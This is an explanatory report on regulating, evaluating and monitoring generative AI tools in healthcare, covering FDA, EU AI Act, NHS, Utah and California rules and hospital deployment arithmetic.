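The insulin adviser needs to be tested on dangerous situations. A patient might report a blood sugar of "seven", which is normal in the units many countries use but life-threatening in American units. The adviser should ask which units the meter shows before it suggests a dose. If a patient reports feeling shaky and sweaty, it should treat this as possible low blood sugar instead of calculating a dose. The test set needs many such cases, even if they are rare in ordinary use, and the maker should report their results separately so that good results on easy cases don't mask failures on dangerous ones.

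The maker could reduce the risk by having fixed rules calculate the dose, as UpDoc's design suggests. It would still have to test whether the language model passes the right information to those rules. If the patient says "eighty" and the model records 180, a correct rule could recommend a dangerous increase.

### What commenters asked for

Classifying even these two products takes judgment, and several commenters want clearer rules. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely.

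The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the framework's two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that makers and reviewers don't classify similar products differently. It opposes sharp boundaries between categories because companies might design products to stay just inside a category instead of making them safer. The Chamber says the FDA should not presume a tool is riskier just because patients use it. It would also replace tests of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, since a competency score could imply human-like ability that the product doesn't have.

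The last point is persuasive for a narrow product such as the insulin adviser, but it is harder to apply to an open-ended chatbot, whose users choose the tasks.

Provider groups want the makers of generative AI medical devices to answer for the devices' safety and performance, and argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is reasonable for the parts that a maker controls, such as the model and its testing, but only the hospital can see how its staff use the tool and whether they catch its errors. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

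**Patients.** Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, also spoke to MedTech Dive and called for more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, even when companies don't market them for health. The two-axis framework would not provide this by itself because it applies only to products that are already devices.

The chief executive of the device maker UpDoc praised the paper and said that without FDA leadership, companies would face either a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad actors. The head of the imaging software company Aidoc called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. When the FDA asked in 2025 about monitoring AI devices in general, MedTech Dive found that patients wanted stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules. The industry group AdvaMed was among those that considered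 existing controls sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. If the industry keeps to that position, the FDA may struggle to get the extra monitoring that would justify requiring less evidence before sale.

Some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. State boards license doctors in the United States, so a federal test modeled on medical licensing could overlap with the boards' role.

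Formal guidance could take months or years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy partly through individual decisions, and authorized its first change control plans in 2020. A maker that can't wait for guidance can ask the FDA for feedback through a pre-submission. It should try to agree with the agency on the intended use, pass marks, graders and type of clinical confirmation before it pays for a study.

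## Meeting European, British and US state requirements

The FDA is still consulting on generative AI. The European Union has already passed a law with accuracy requirements, but its main duties don't apply yet. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a written safety argument for the software it uses, and some US states have set their own conditions for AI in care. A buyer can learn from all of these rules, because a supplier that sells in several places may already have the evidence they require.

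### Accuracy and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to MDCG (2025), a Q&A endorsed by representatives of all member states, this rule covers devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III but not most of Class I, the lowest class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or above, so an insulin adviser would be high-risk. A program that only transcribes consultations may not be a device. Devices that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house exemption aren't high-risk, even if an equivalent commercial product is.

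Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a high-risk system's life, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems. The maker of a language model could test this by rewording questions or planting a false detail in a patient's record.

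The maker must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. This turns an advertising figure into part of the product's legal documentation, but the maker still chooses the metric. "98.5% accurate" could refer to atomic claims, sentences or whole notes. An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges makers to present this information clearly and without misleading statements. A buyer would learn much more from an entry like this invented one:

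> Clinicians checked 1,000 draft discharge summaries from four hospitals against the full records before any physician had edited the drafts. They found a serious unsupported statement in 30 (3.0%, 95% interval 2.0% to 4.3%) and a serious omission in 70.

Makers also have to define their metrics and thresholds before testing, as MDCG explains, so they set their own pass mark but can't choose it after seeing the results. If the maker in this example had promised a rate below 4%, the measured 3.0% would pass, but the upper limit of 4.3% would not. The Act doesn't specify which of the two has to meet the threshold. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from a Brussels research center, treats the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" as an open question, citing the wide range of technologies and uses the Act covers.

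According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable the people who supervise the system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A stop button isn't always the right safeguard, and MDCG warns against letting staff interrupt a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment if that would leave the patient at risk.

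A maker could meet the AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias with a training page and an on-screen warning, while physicians still miss half of the wrong doses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Staffing is part of that context, since a physician with 20 summaries to sign before noon will check each one less carefully. The hospital therefore has to measure how many errors its own staff catch, whatever oversight the instructions for use describe.

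### Clinical evaluation and the outside check

The AI Act's duties add to the EU's medical device rules, which already require manufacturers to show through a clinical evaluation that a device is safe, performs as intended and, where relevant, benefits the intended patients. The evaluation may require a clinical investigation with patients.

The two sets of rules cover different parts of a reliability claim. For the insulin adviser, the AI Act would require a declared accuracy level, such as the share of recommended doses that fall within a safe range. The clinical evaluation would have to show how using the adviser affects patients' blood sugar. High accuracy wouldn't make up for poor blood sugar results, which could still occur if patients misread the advice or entered the wrong readings. The maker can keep the evidence for both requirements in one technical file.

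A notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to check products, assesses both parts in one procedure. But for products in Classes IIa and IIb, it reviews the technical files of only a representative sample of a maker's devices. MDCG confirms that this sampling also applies to AI. A certificate therefore doesn't prove that anyone outside the company read the accuracy tests for a particular product. A hospital can ask the supplier whether the notified body reviewed that product's file, and which version of the model the file described.

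### When the duties apply

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A maker that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard has appeared, on quality management. Makers who are preparing accuracy evidence now therefore have no official method to follow.

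A maker that lawfully sells the first unit of a device before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. The medical device rules still apply during this grace period. It spares makers from recertifying products that work well, but it also gives them a reason to delay upgrading to a better language model, because the upgrade could bring the product under the full rules.

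The AI Act's duties for medical devices may shrink before they take effect. Lawmakers refused industry groups' request to apply AI requirements through the device rules alone, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, which duties it can limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. A separate December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. A contract that runs past 2028 should therefore list the accuracy evidence the hospital wants, not just require "compliance with the AI Act".

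### High-risk uses in business

*Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses outside product safety law. The table shows some of these uses beside similar ones that the annex leaves out.

| High-risk | Not on the list |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Pricing car or home insurance |
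| Filtering job applications | Drafting a job advertisement |
| Helping a judge research and apply the law | Helping a law firm do its own research |
| Prioritizing emergency patients | Answering an airline's customers |

A bank can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI by building credit scoring into a larger product. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk whatever else it does. But a chatbot that only explains the bank's overdraft fees is not on the high-risk list, even if it is wrong far more often than the credit model.

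The outside check is also weaker for most of these uses. MDCG explains that makers of systems in most Annex III categories assess their own compliance, without a notified body. A bank could therefore receive a credit-scoring system whose accuracy figure no outsider has reviewed. The bank can fill that gap with the kind of independent review that US supervisors used to expect under SR 11-7. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device follows the device procedure instead.

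### Safety cases in the NHS

In England, two NHS standards require a *clinical safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a health IT system is safe enough for its stated use. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys the system. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, and keep a *hazard log* of the ways the system could harm patients.

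The log has to be specific. Patients with arthritis, for example, usually take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The table shows what an entry for an AI note-taking tool might contain.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The drafted note states a false dose. The patient says "10 mg once a week" and the draft says "10 mg daily". |
| Possible causes | The model substitutes a more common frequency, or the recording is unclear. |
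| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes from the note, and the patient suffers fatal bone marrow damage. |
| Initial risk | Severity "major", likelihood "medium": 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Manufacturer's controls | The software highlights every dose, links it to the transcript and warns if it differs from the current prescription. |
| Hospital's controls | The clinician confirms each dose before signing, and a pharmacist checks high-risk drugs. |
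| Evidence | Results of a test in which clinicians reviewed drafts with planted dose errors |
| Remaining risk | Severity "major", likelihood "very low": 2 out of 5 |
| Owner and review | A named person, with a new review after every model update |

The controls make harm less likely but no less severe, because a daily dose of methotrexate is just as dangerous if the controls miss it. Unlike a plain hallucination rate, the entry records both likelihood and severity.

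The likelihood words in the log can still describe a hazard that produces many errors. If the tool drafts 50,000 notes a year and one in 2,000 contains a wrong dose, that is 25 wrong doses, and if clinicians catch 80% of them, five will enter patients' records each year. One person might call that likelihood "very low" and another "medium". The clinical safety officer should write the estimated number next to the word, along with the size of the test behind it. To support a rate below 1 in 2,000, the test needs about 6,000 notes with no wrong doses.

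A control can also go untested even though it appears in both logs. A manufacturer may list "the clinician reviews the draft" as its main control, which passes the risk to the hospital. If the hospital then copies that line into its own log without testing whether the review works, the second log adds almost no safety.

NHS England applied these standards to note-taking tools in *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025). It expects suppliers and hospitals to complete their safety cases, and clinicians to check the drafts. It also says that tools that use generative AI to summarize consultations are likely to count as medical devices and so need at least Class I registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator. This is stricter than in the United States, where many such tools currently stay outside FDA review.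 But manufacturers of ordinary Class I devices declare their own compliance, so registration doesn't mean the MHRA has checked a tool's hallucination rate.

### The MHRA's trials and the National Commission

To find better ways to test such products, the MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024. It lets companies work with regulators on difficult questions of evidence before the rules are settled. The first group included Philips software that drafts the concluding section of radiology reports, and SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions about national guidelines. A second group, announced in 2025, covered AI note-taking, among other uses. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, so a supplier shouldn't present it as proof of accuracy.

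In September 2025 the agency also set up an independent advisory body to recommend a new framework, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the body's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentage may not represent clinicians or the public, but it shows that many people who follow these rules closely want them changed.

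The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. They include a staged rollout for new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 in October. Accepting a recommendation doesn't put it into force, so hospitals still have to work with the existing device rules and the two NHS standards.

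How much a staged rollout protects patients depends on the number of cases in each stage and on what happens when someone finds an error.

### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a staged pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

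By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 3%. If the next 400 were also error-free, the limit would fall to 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The table shows how often an AI with a given error rate would get through each stage without a mistake.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
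| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose an AI that is wrong in one case in 20, but it would often miss one that is wrong in one case in 100. The second stage would catch the more accurate AI's errors too, though by then the patient may have started the treatment. These figures assume that the physician notices every error. A physician who sees only the patient's answers and photographs can't spot a problem that the AI failed to ask about.

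For most patients, this may be enough evidence. A poor choice of acne cream usually causes irritation or a few wasted weeks, so an error rate somewhere below 0.6% could be acceptable in exchange for quicker treatment. But 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can cause death.

The 500 patients may also include too few unusual cases. Doctors generally avoid prescribing retinoids, a common type of acne drug, during pregnancy. If the list includes a retinoid and 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant, making no errors with those 10 would still be compatible with an error rate of about 26% among pregnant patients. A fixed rule that blocks the drug for pregnant patients would protect them better than a larger sample.

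The value of the weekly checks depends on their size. If a physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 5%, the chance that the sample contains an error is 64% after one week and 87% after two. If the rate rises only to 1%, the weekly chance is 18%. Small samples can therefore detect a sudden failure quickly but could take months to reveal a modest decline.

### Disclosure in California

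California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed.

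That exemption makes sense if the review works, because a notice on every message might lead patients to distrust good advice or stop noticing the notices. But the law doesn't require a clinic to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If 1,000 drafts contain 30 errors and a nurse catches 15, the other 15 reach patients without a notice that AI was involved. Without review, all 30 would reach patients, but with a notice. A clinic that wants both review and a notice can add the notice to reviewed messages too.

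### No numerical limit on hallucinations

None of the rules described here sets a maximum hallucination rate. They differ mainly in what the supplier or hospital has to document and who checks it.

| Rule | Main demand | Who checks | Numerical limit on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, medical devices (AI duties from August 2028) | Declared accuracy, human oversight and clinical evaluation | A notified body, sometimes by sampling | None |
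| EU, credit scoring (from December 2027) | Declared accuracy and human oversight | The maker itself | None |
| NHS in England | A safety case and hazard log from both maker and hospital | Each organization's clinical safety officer | None |
| Utah acne pilot | Physician review that loosens with the number of patients | A physician | None reported |
| California AB 3030 | A notice to the patient, or review by a provider | The provider | None |

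The FDA's discussion paper doesn't propose a single general limit on errors either. Regulators have good reasons to avoid one. A supplier could meet it by counting atomic claims instead of sentences or by leaving more out, and it would count harmless and dangerous errors equally.

Having no limit also causes problems, because each maker can decide what is good enough and buyers can't easily compare products. A limit could work for a narrow task with a fixed unit, such as wrong drug doses per 1,000 notes, measured before and after a clinician's review. Regulators would first have to agree on how to count errors, and the AI Act asks the European Commission to encourage that work.

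Until then, buyers can ask for evidence that stricter regimes require. For example, an American hospital considering a note-taking tool that is also sold to the NHS can ask for the manufacturer's hazard log, although no US rule requires one. If the log has no entry for a wrong dose, the hospital should ask why before it looks at the hallucination rate.

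## Deciding whether to deploy and monitoring afterwards

Regulators leave most of the decision to the hospital or business that buys the system. The buyer has to weigh the supplier's figures, its own tests and what it knows about its staff, then keep checking that its decision is still sound. Many buyers are poorly equipped to do this. *Hospitals Adopt AI Without Testing It First* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that over 90% of health systems have deployed AI from outside suppliers but fewer than half can properly test it, though the article doesn't name the survey behind these figures. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University white paper that draws on discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators, found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when clinicians use AI.

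### Building the safety case

A hospital outside the NHS can write a safety case too. The statement of use comes first because it determines what evidence the hospital needs. For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, it might read:

> The tool drafts summaries for adults on the general medical wards. The physician who treated the patient edits and signs each draft before it leaves the hospital. Staff do not use the tool for children or for patients with paper records.

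An open-ended chat tool is much harder to test across all its uses. Joyce and colleagues say that the team deploying a general-purpose tool should define its range of uses and assess safety across all of them. Shah and colleagues at Stanford sorted clinicians' questions to ChatEHR into 849 clusters of medical tasks, far too many to test one by one.

The hospital then lists the ways the tool could hurt someone. For each hazard, it makes a claim that a test could disprove, gives the evidence for it, and records what remains uncertain. The figures in this example are invented.

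| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong drug dose | Fewer than 1 in 150 drafts contain one | None in 500 drafts from past records | Only four of the patients took methotrexate |
| A missing test result | Drafts list at least 97% of results still pending at discharge | Drafts listed 591 of 600 | The count left out tests ordered by other hospitals |
| Physicians overlook errors | They catch at least half of serious errors | They caught 35 of 50 planted errors (95% interval 55% to 82%) | They knew it was an exercise, and their attention may fade |
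| The supplier changes the model | No new version reaches patients untested | The contract fixes the version and requires 30 days' notice | The supplier could change its instructions to the model without calling that a new version |

The last column shows what the hospital needs to monitor. The hospital could settle the doubt about methotrexate before launch by testing more patients who take the drug, but only months of use can show whether physicians stay attentive.

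People who want the tool will usually write the safety case, and they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a second team review the deploying team's work, with no members in common if possible. They also want named people to be responsible for each safeguard, for version updates and for the final decision.

### Estimating how many patients the errors harm

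Suppose the hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, reviewers miss 30% of these, and 10% of the missed errors cause harm, the expected number of patients harmed is

20,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 12 a year.

All three percentages are uncertain, so the hospital should see what happens when they change.

| Assumption | Drafts with a serious error | Share reviewers miss | Missed errors that cause harm | Patients harmed a year |
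|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 2% | 30% | 10% | 12 |
| Reviewers become less careful | 2% | 60% | 10% | 24 |
| The supplier then halves the error rate | 1% | 60% | 10% | 12 |
| All three inputs are favorable | 1% | 20% | 5% | 2 |
| All three inputs are unfavorable | 3.5% | 45% | 20% | 63 |

If reviewers start missing 60% of errors, the supplier has to halve the model's error rate just to bring the result back to 12. The results in the last two rows differ thirtyfold, even though their first two inputs vary roughly within the margin of error of ordinary tests. For example, if a test found 10 serious errors in 500 drafts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 3.6%.

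Whether harming 12 patients a year is acceptable depends on how many would be harmed without the tool. If 1% of the summaries that physicians write unaided contain a serious error, those 200 errors a year would harm 20 patients at the same 10% rate. The tool would prevent eight cases of harm a year, so refusing to deploy it because it harms 12 patients would be a mistake.

The 10% is the hardest input to measure, but it doesn't affect which option is safer if both kinds of error are equally harmful, as the UCSF comparison of AI and physician errors suggests they may be. In that case, the hospital only has to compare how many serious errors remain in signed summaries. With the tool, the rate is 0.6% (a 2% error rate × the 30% of errors that reviewers miss), compared with 1% without it. The tool is less safe if reviewers miss more than half of its serious errors.

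The 1% is uncertain too. If the hospital checked 500 of its existing summaries and found five serious errors, the interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The tool might therefore be somewhat worse than current practice or much better, which is a good reason to begin with a small deployment that the hospital can reverse.

Time savings also count. If the tool saved three minutes per summary, the upper end of what Stanford measured in its discharge-summary pilot, it would save 1,000 hours a year. The hospital would gain both time and safety if the tool harmed 12 patients a year instead of 20, but if it harmed 24, the hospital would be accepting four more harmed patients a year in exchange for the time saved.

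Buyers should check whether anyone measured the time savings in a business case. Shah and colleagues value ChatEHR's chat tool at about $2.2 million a year by assuming that each query saves ten minutes of a physician's time at $120 an hour. If each query saves three minutes, the value falls to about $660,000. Both figures are far above the roughly $20,000 a year that Stanford pays in model fees, but Stanford also pays the staff who build and run the system. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that saved minutes often come in fragments too short to use for other work.

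### Four stages and the findings that should stop them

The hospital can limit the harm from a wrong estimate by expanding use in stages. Utah's acne pilot loosens oversight after a set number of patients, but the hospital can also make each expansion depend on results.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Local retrospective test | Generates drafts for 500 past discharges and marks them | 16 or more contain a serious error, or one group of patients does much worse |
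| Shadow deployment | Generates drafts for live discharges for four weeks, hides them from the wards and marks 150 | Drafts are late, lack recent results or contain clearly more errors than in the first test |
| Supervised use | Lets two wards edit and sign drafts, with a second clinician checking each summary before release | Physicians miss more than half of serious errors, or save no time |
| Sampled review | Extends the tool to all general medical wards and marks 150 random drafts a month | An alarm based on the monthly counts, or a single error that causes death or lasting injury |

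The limit of 16 in the retrospective test balances the risk of failing a good tool against the risk of passing a bad one. A tool with a true error rate of 2% would fail about 5% of the time, and a tool with a rate of 4% would fail about 85% of the time.

Shadow deployment can reveal problems that tests on past records miss. For example, a past record includes the laboratory result that arrived at 10 a.m. on the day of discharge, but a tool that writes its draft the night before won't have it. *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter in a handbook on AI governance, recommends using this stage to look for differences between patient groups that did not appear in past data. For tools that issue warnings, it also recommends counting how many warnings staff would receive and how many would be false.

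Supervised use shows whether staff find the output useful. In two early Stanford pilots, reviewers judged two-thirds of the AI's pre-visit summaries for one clinic usable, but only an eighth of its shift summaries for nurses. Both pilots were small, but one usable summary in eight is a clear enough result to stop a rollout until developers improve the tool.

This stage provides less evidence about how well physicians catch errors. If the two wards produce 1,000 summaries, only about 20 drafts will contain a serious error. If physicians miss six of these, the 95% interval for the share they miss runs from 12% to 54%. The hospital should combine this result with a test using planted errors.

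Going slowly can also harm patients. If the tool would prevent eight cases of harm a year, a six-month delay means four more cases. A hospital should therefore set an end date for each stage and move on when the results are good enough.

### Detecting a rise in errors

If 2% of drafts contain a certain kind of error, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^150). A sample of that size is therefore large enough to reveal most such problems, but too small to show reliably that one has grown. At a 2% error rate, the hospital expects to find three errors in each month's sample. If the rate doubles to 4%, it expects six, but it will often find five or six by chance when the rate is still 2%.

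Suppose the hospital sets an alarm at seven errors a month. After the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm will sound in only about four months out of ten. Lowering the threshold to five would catch the change in seven months out of ten, but it would also cause about two false alarms a year.

A cumulative sum chart, which factories have used since the 1950s, does better by carrying evidence forward from month to month. Each month the hospital adds the number of errors found to a running total and subtracts four, which is between the three errors expected at the old rate and the six expected at the doubled rate. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches six. If the monthly counts are 6, 5, 6 and 5, the totals are 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month even though no monthly count reached seven.

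| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 3% | Average time to detect a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven errors in one month | 2.6 years | 6 months | 2.5 months |
| Eight errors in one month | 7.5 years | 12 months | 4 months |
| Running total reaches six | 11.5 years | 9 months | 3.6 months |

The running total does better in every column than an alarm at eight. An alarm at seven is faster, and its false alarms are tolerable for a hospital that tracks one kind of error in one tool. But a hospital that tracks three kinds of error in each of 20 tools would get about 23 false alarms a year with that rule and about five with the running total.

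No alarm rule can make up for a small sample. If reviewers marked 300 drafts a month and raised an alarm at 12 errors, they would catch a doubling of the error rate in just over half of the affected months, with a false alarm less than once in four years. At ten minutes per draft, marking would take 50 hours a month instead of 25. An AI grader could mark many more drafts, if people regularly check its work.

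In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence about which monitoring methods work best for clinical AI as "sparse and heterogeneous". The arithmetic above assumes that the sample is random, that markers apply the same standard every month and that one error doesn't make another more likely. If a new marker is stricter, the chart will show a rise in errors even if the true error rate hasn't changed.

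When an alarm goes off, staff should investigate by first having someone else re-mark the errors, then checking whether the model, the records or the patients have changed. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide in advance when to pause a tool and how staff will do the work without it.

Monitoring is the greatest burden for small hospitals. Marking 150 drafts a month takes 300 hours a year, which is manageable if the tool saves 1,000. A hospital with 2,000 discharges a year would save only about 100 hours, less than the marking would take. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some rural hospitals may lack the staff for ongoing monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. Such hospitals could share test results with others that use the same configuration and concentrate on checking whether their own staff catch errors.

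### Checking the reviewers

Monthly checks of the drafts would not show that reviewers had become less careful. In the worked example, harm doubled without any change in the model. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that "locked" models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale. That might be reasonable for a device whose performance depends little on its users.

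Checking signed summaries is a weak way to detect this. Serious errors in them would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, so a quarterly sample of 450 would contain an average of 2.7 errors before the change and 5.4 after. An alarm set at seven errors would catch the change only 30% of the time.

An exercise with planted errors works much better. Each quarter, physicians could edit copies of old drafts that together contain 50 known errors and are kept separate from live records. If physicians normally miss 30% of errors, an alarm triggered by 22 or more missed errors would be false in about 2.5% of quarters. If they began missing 60%, each exercise would have a 99% chance of triggering the alarm. Physicians will probably be more careful in an exercise than on a busy ward, so the result is more useful for detecting a decline than for estimating how many errors they miss in practice.

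User ratings are a poor substitute for either check. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback, and 73% of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive. Yet when software checked 719 ChatEHR summaries against the records, half contained at least two unsupported claims. Some of those claims may have been trivial, but users may have missed others.

### Retesting when the supplier changes the model

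Stanford keeps a set of test cases, with answers marked by clinicians, for each of its automated tasks and reruns it whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. A hospital that buys its software can do the same with its private local cases before the new version reaches the wards.

Running both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version makes a serious error in 10 of 500 cases and the new one in 18. If these were separate samples and the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. But if both versions were run on the same cases and shared eight failures, the update fixed two cases and broke ten. With equally good versions, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Staff should read the new failures even if the overall error rate has barely changed, because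 reviewers used to looking for the old version's mistakes may miss new ones.

The information a model receives can also change while the model stays the same. Stanford periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again and compares them with the saved copies. This can reveal a failed data feed or a change in how clinicians record something, neither of which would show up in a test that reused the saved copies.

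Running each case several times shows whether errors are concentrated in a few cases or scattered across many. Suppose a hospital runs 100 cases five times each and finds serious errors in 10 of the 500 outputs. If two cases failed every time, something in those records is causing the errors, and the supplier may be able to fix it. If ten cases failed once each, the errors are closer to random, and a single run would have missed most of the vulnerable cases. The hospital should then make sure the software saves the exact draft the physician reviewed, since a regenerated summary can differ in meaning, as Epic's often did.

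### Incident reports

Samples are unlikely to catch rare errors. An error that appears in one summary in 10,000 would occur about twice a year at the example hospital, and the monthly samples would have about a one-in-six chance of including either one. But 100 similar hospitals would produce about 200 such errors a year. If staff noticed and reported only 5% of them to one central body, it would receive about ten reports of the same problem a year.

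ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, has expanded its reporting network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses that involve AI. Reporting is free and confidential, and ECRI's specialists investigate the reports, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. In an ECRI survey of 124 leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance, nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

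The 9% is a share of leaders (about 11 people), not of AI outputs. It could understate how many organizations had such an error, since leaders can only report what they hear about. Incident reports have the same limitation. A hospital with more reports may have a worse tool or staff who are better at noticing errors.

Duke Health makes reporting easier by adding an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone uses the flag, a clinician and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation. But Joyce and colleagues warn that staff don't always know AI was involved. A hospital could address this by labeling each summary with the model version that drafted it.

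### Oversight in practice

Some published accounts suggest that hospitals pay much less attention to AI tools after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool afterwards. Yesil concludes that human oversight stops as soon as the software goes live.

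The review found no formal oversight mechanism reported in its 12 studies, but this doesn't show that hospitals lack one. A hospital may have a mechanism that the study doesn't report, particularly if the researchers stopped writing soon after launch. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with 22% of deployments having such a mechanism. Some large academic centers do have formal oversight. Stanford collects clinicians' corrections within several of its automated tasks, and Duke assigns a clinical owner to each tool. The review still gives buyers good reason to ask a reference hospital who checks the tool now, and to ask to see last month's results.

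### Who is responsible for an error

In comments to the FDA, hospitals and manufacturers disagreed about how much monitoring manufacturers should have to do. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their models, because hospitals often can't inspect the models themselves. A manufacturer can also spot a fault that appears across many hospitals, but it needs the hospitals' data to know how many errors physicians miss.

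In 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) proposed dividing responsibility by giving separate duties to physicians, AI developers and the organizations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In its issue brief, the AMA objects to making physicians the last barrier between a tool's errors and the patient, because others decide much about how the tool works and how hospitals use it. It also criticizes suppliers' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, a customer might have to pay the supplier's losses when a patient sues.

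In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data, and wants hospitals to be responsible for harmful errors by tools they require staff to use. These are proposals, and existing contracts can shield developers instead. In an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool, the software's developer was not liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

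The AMA represents the physicians its proposal would protect, and broad protection from liability could give them less reason to check drafts carefully, which matters when the safety case depends on their checking. But the threat of a lawsuit can't help physicians find an error they can't see. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may have no way to check what the model received. A fair division would hold physicians responsible for carefully reviewing what they can see, and suppliers and hospitals responsible for the data and the software.

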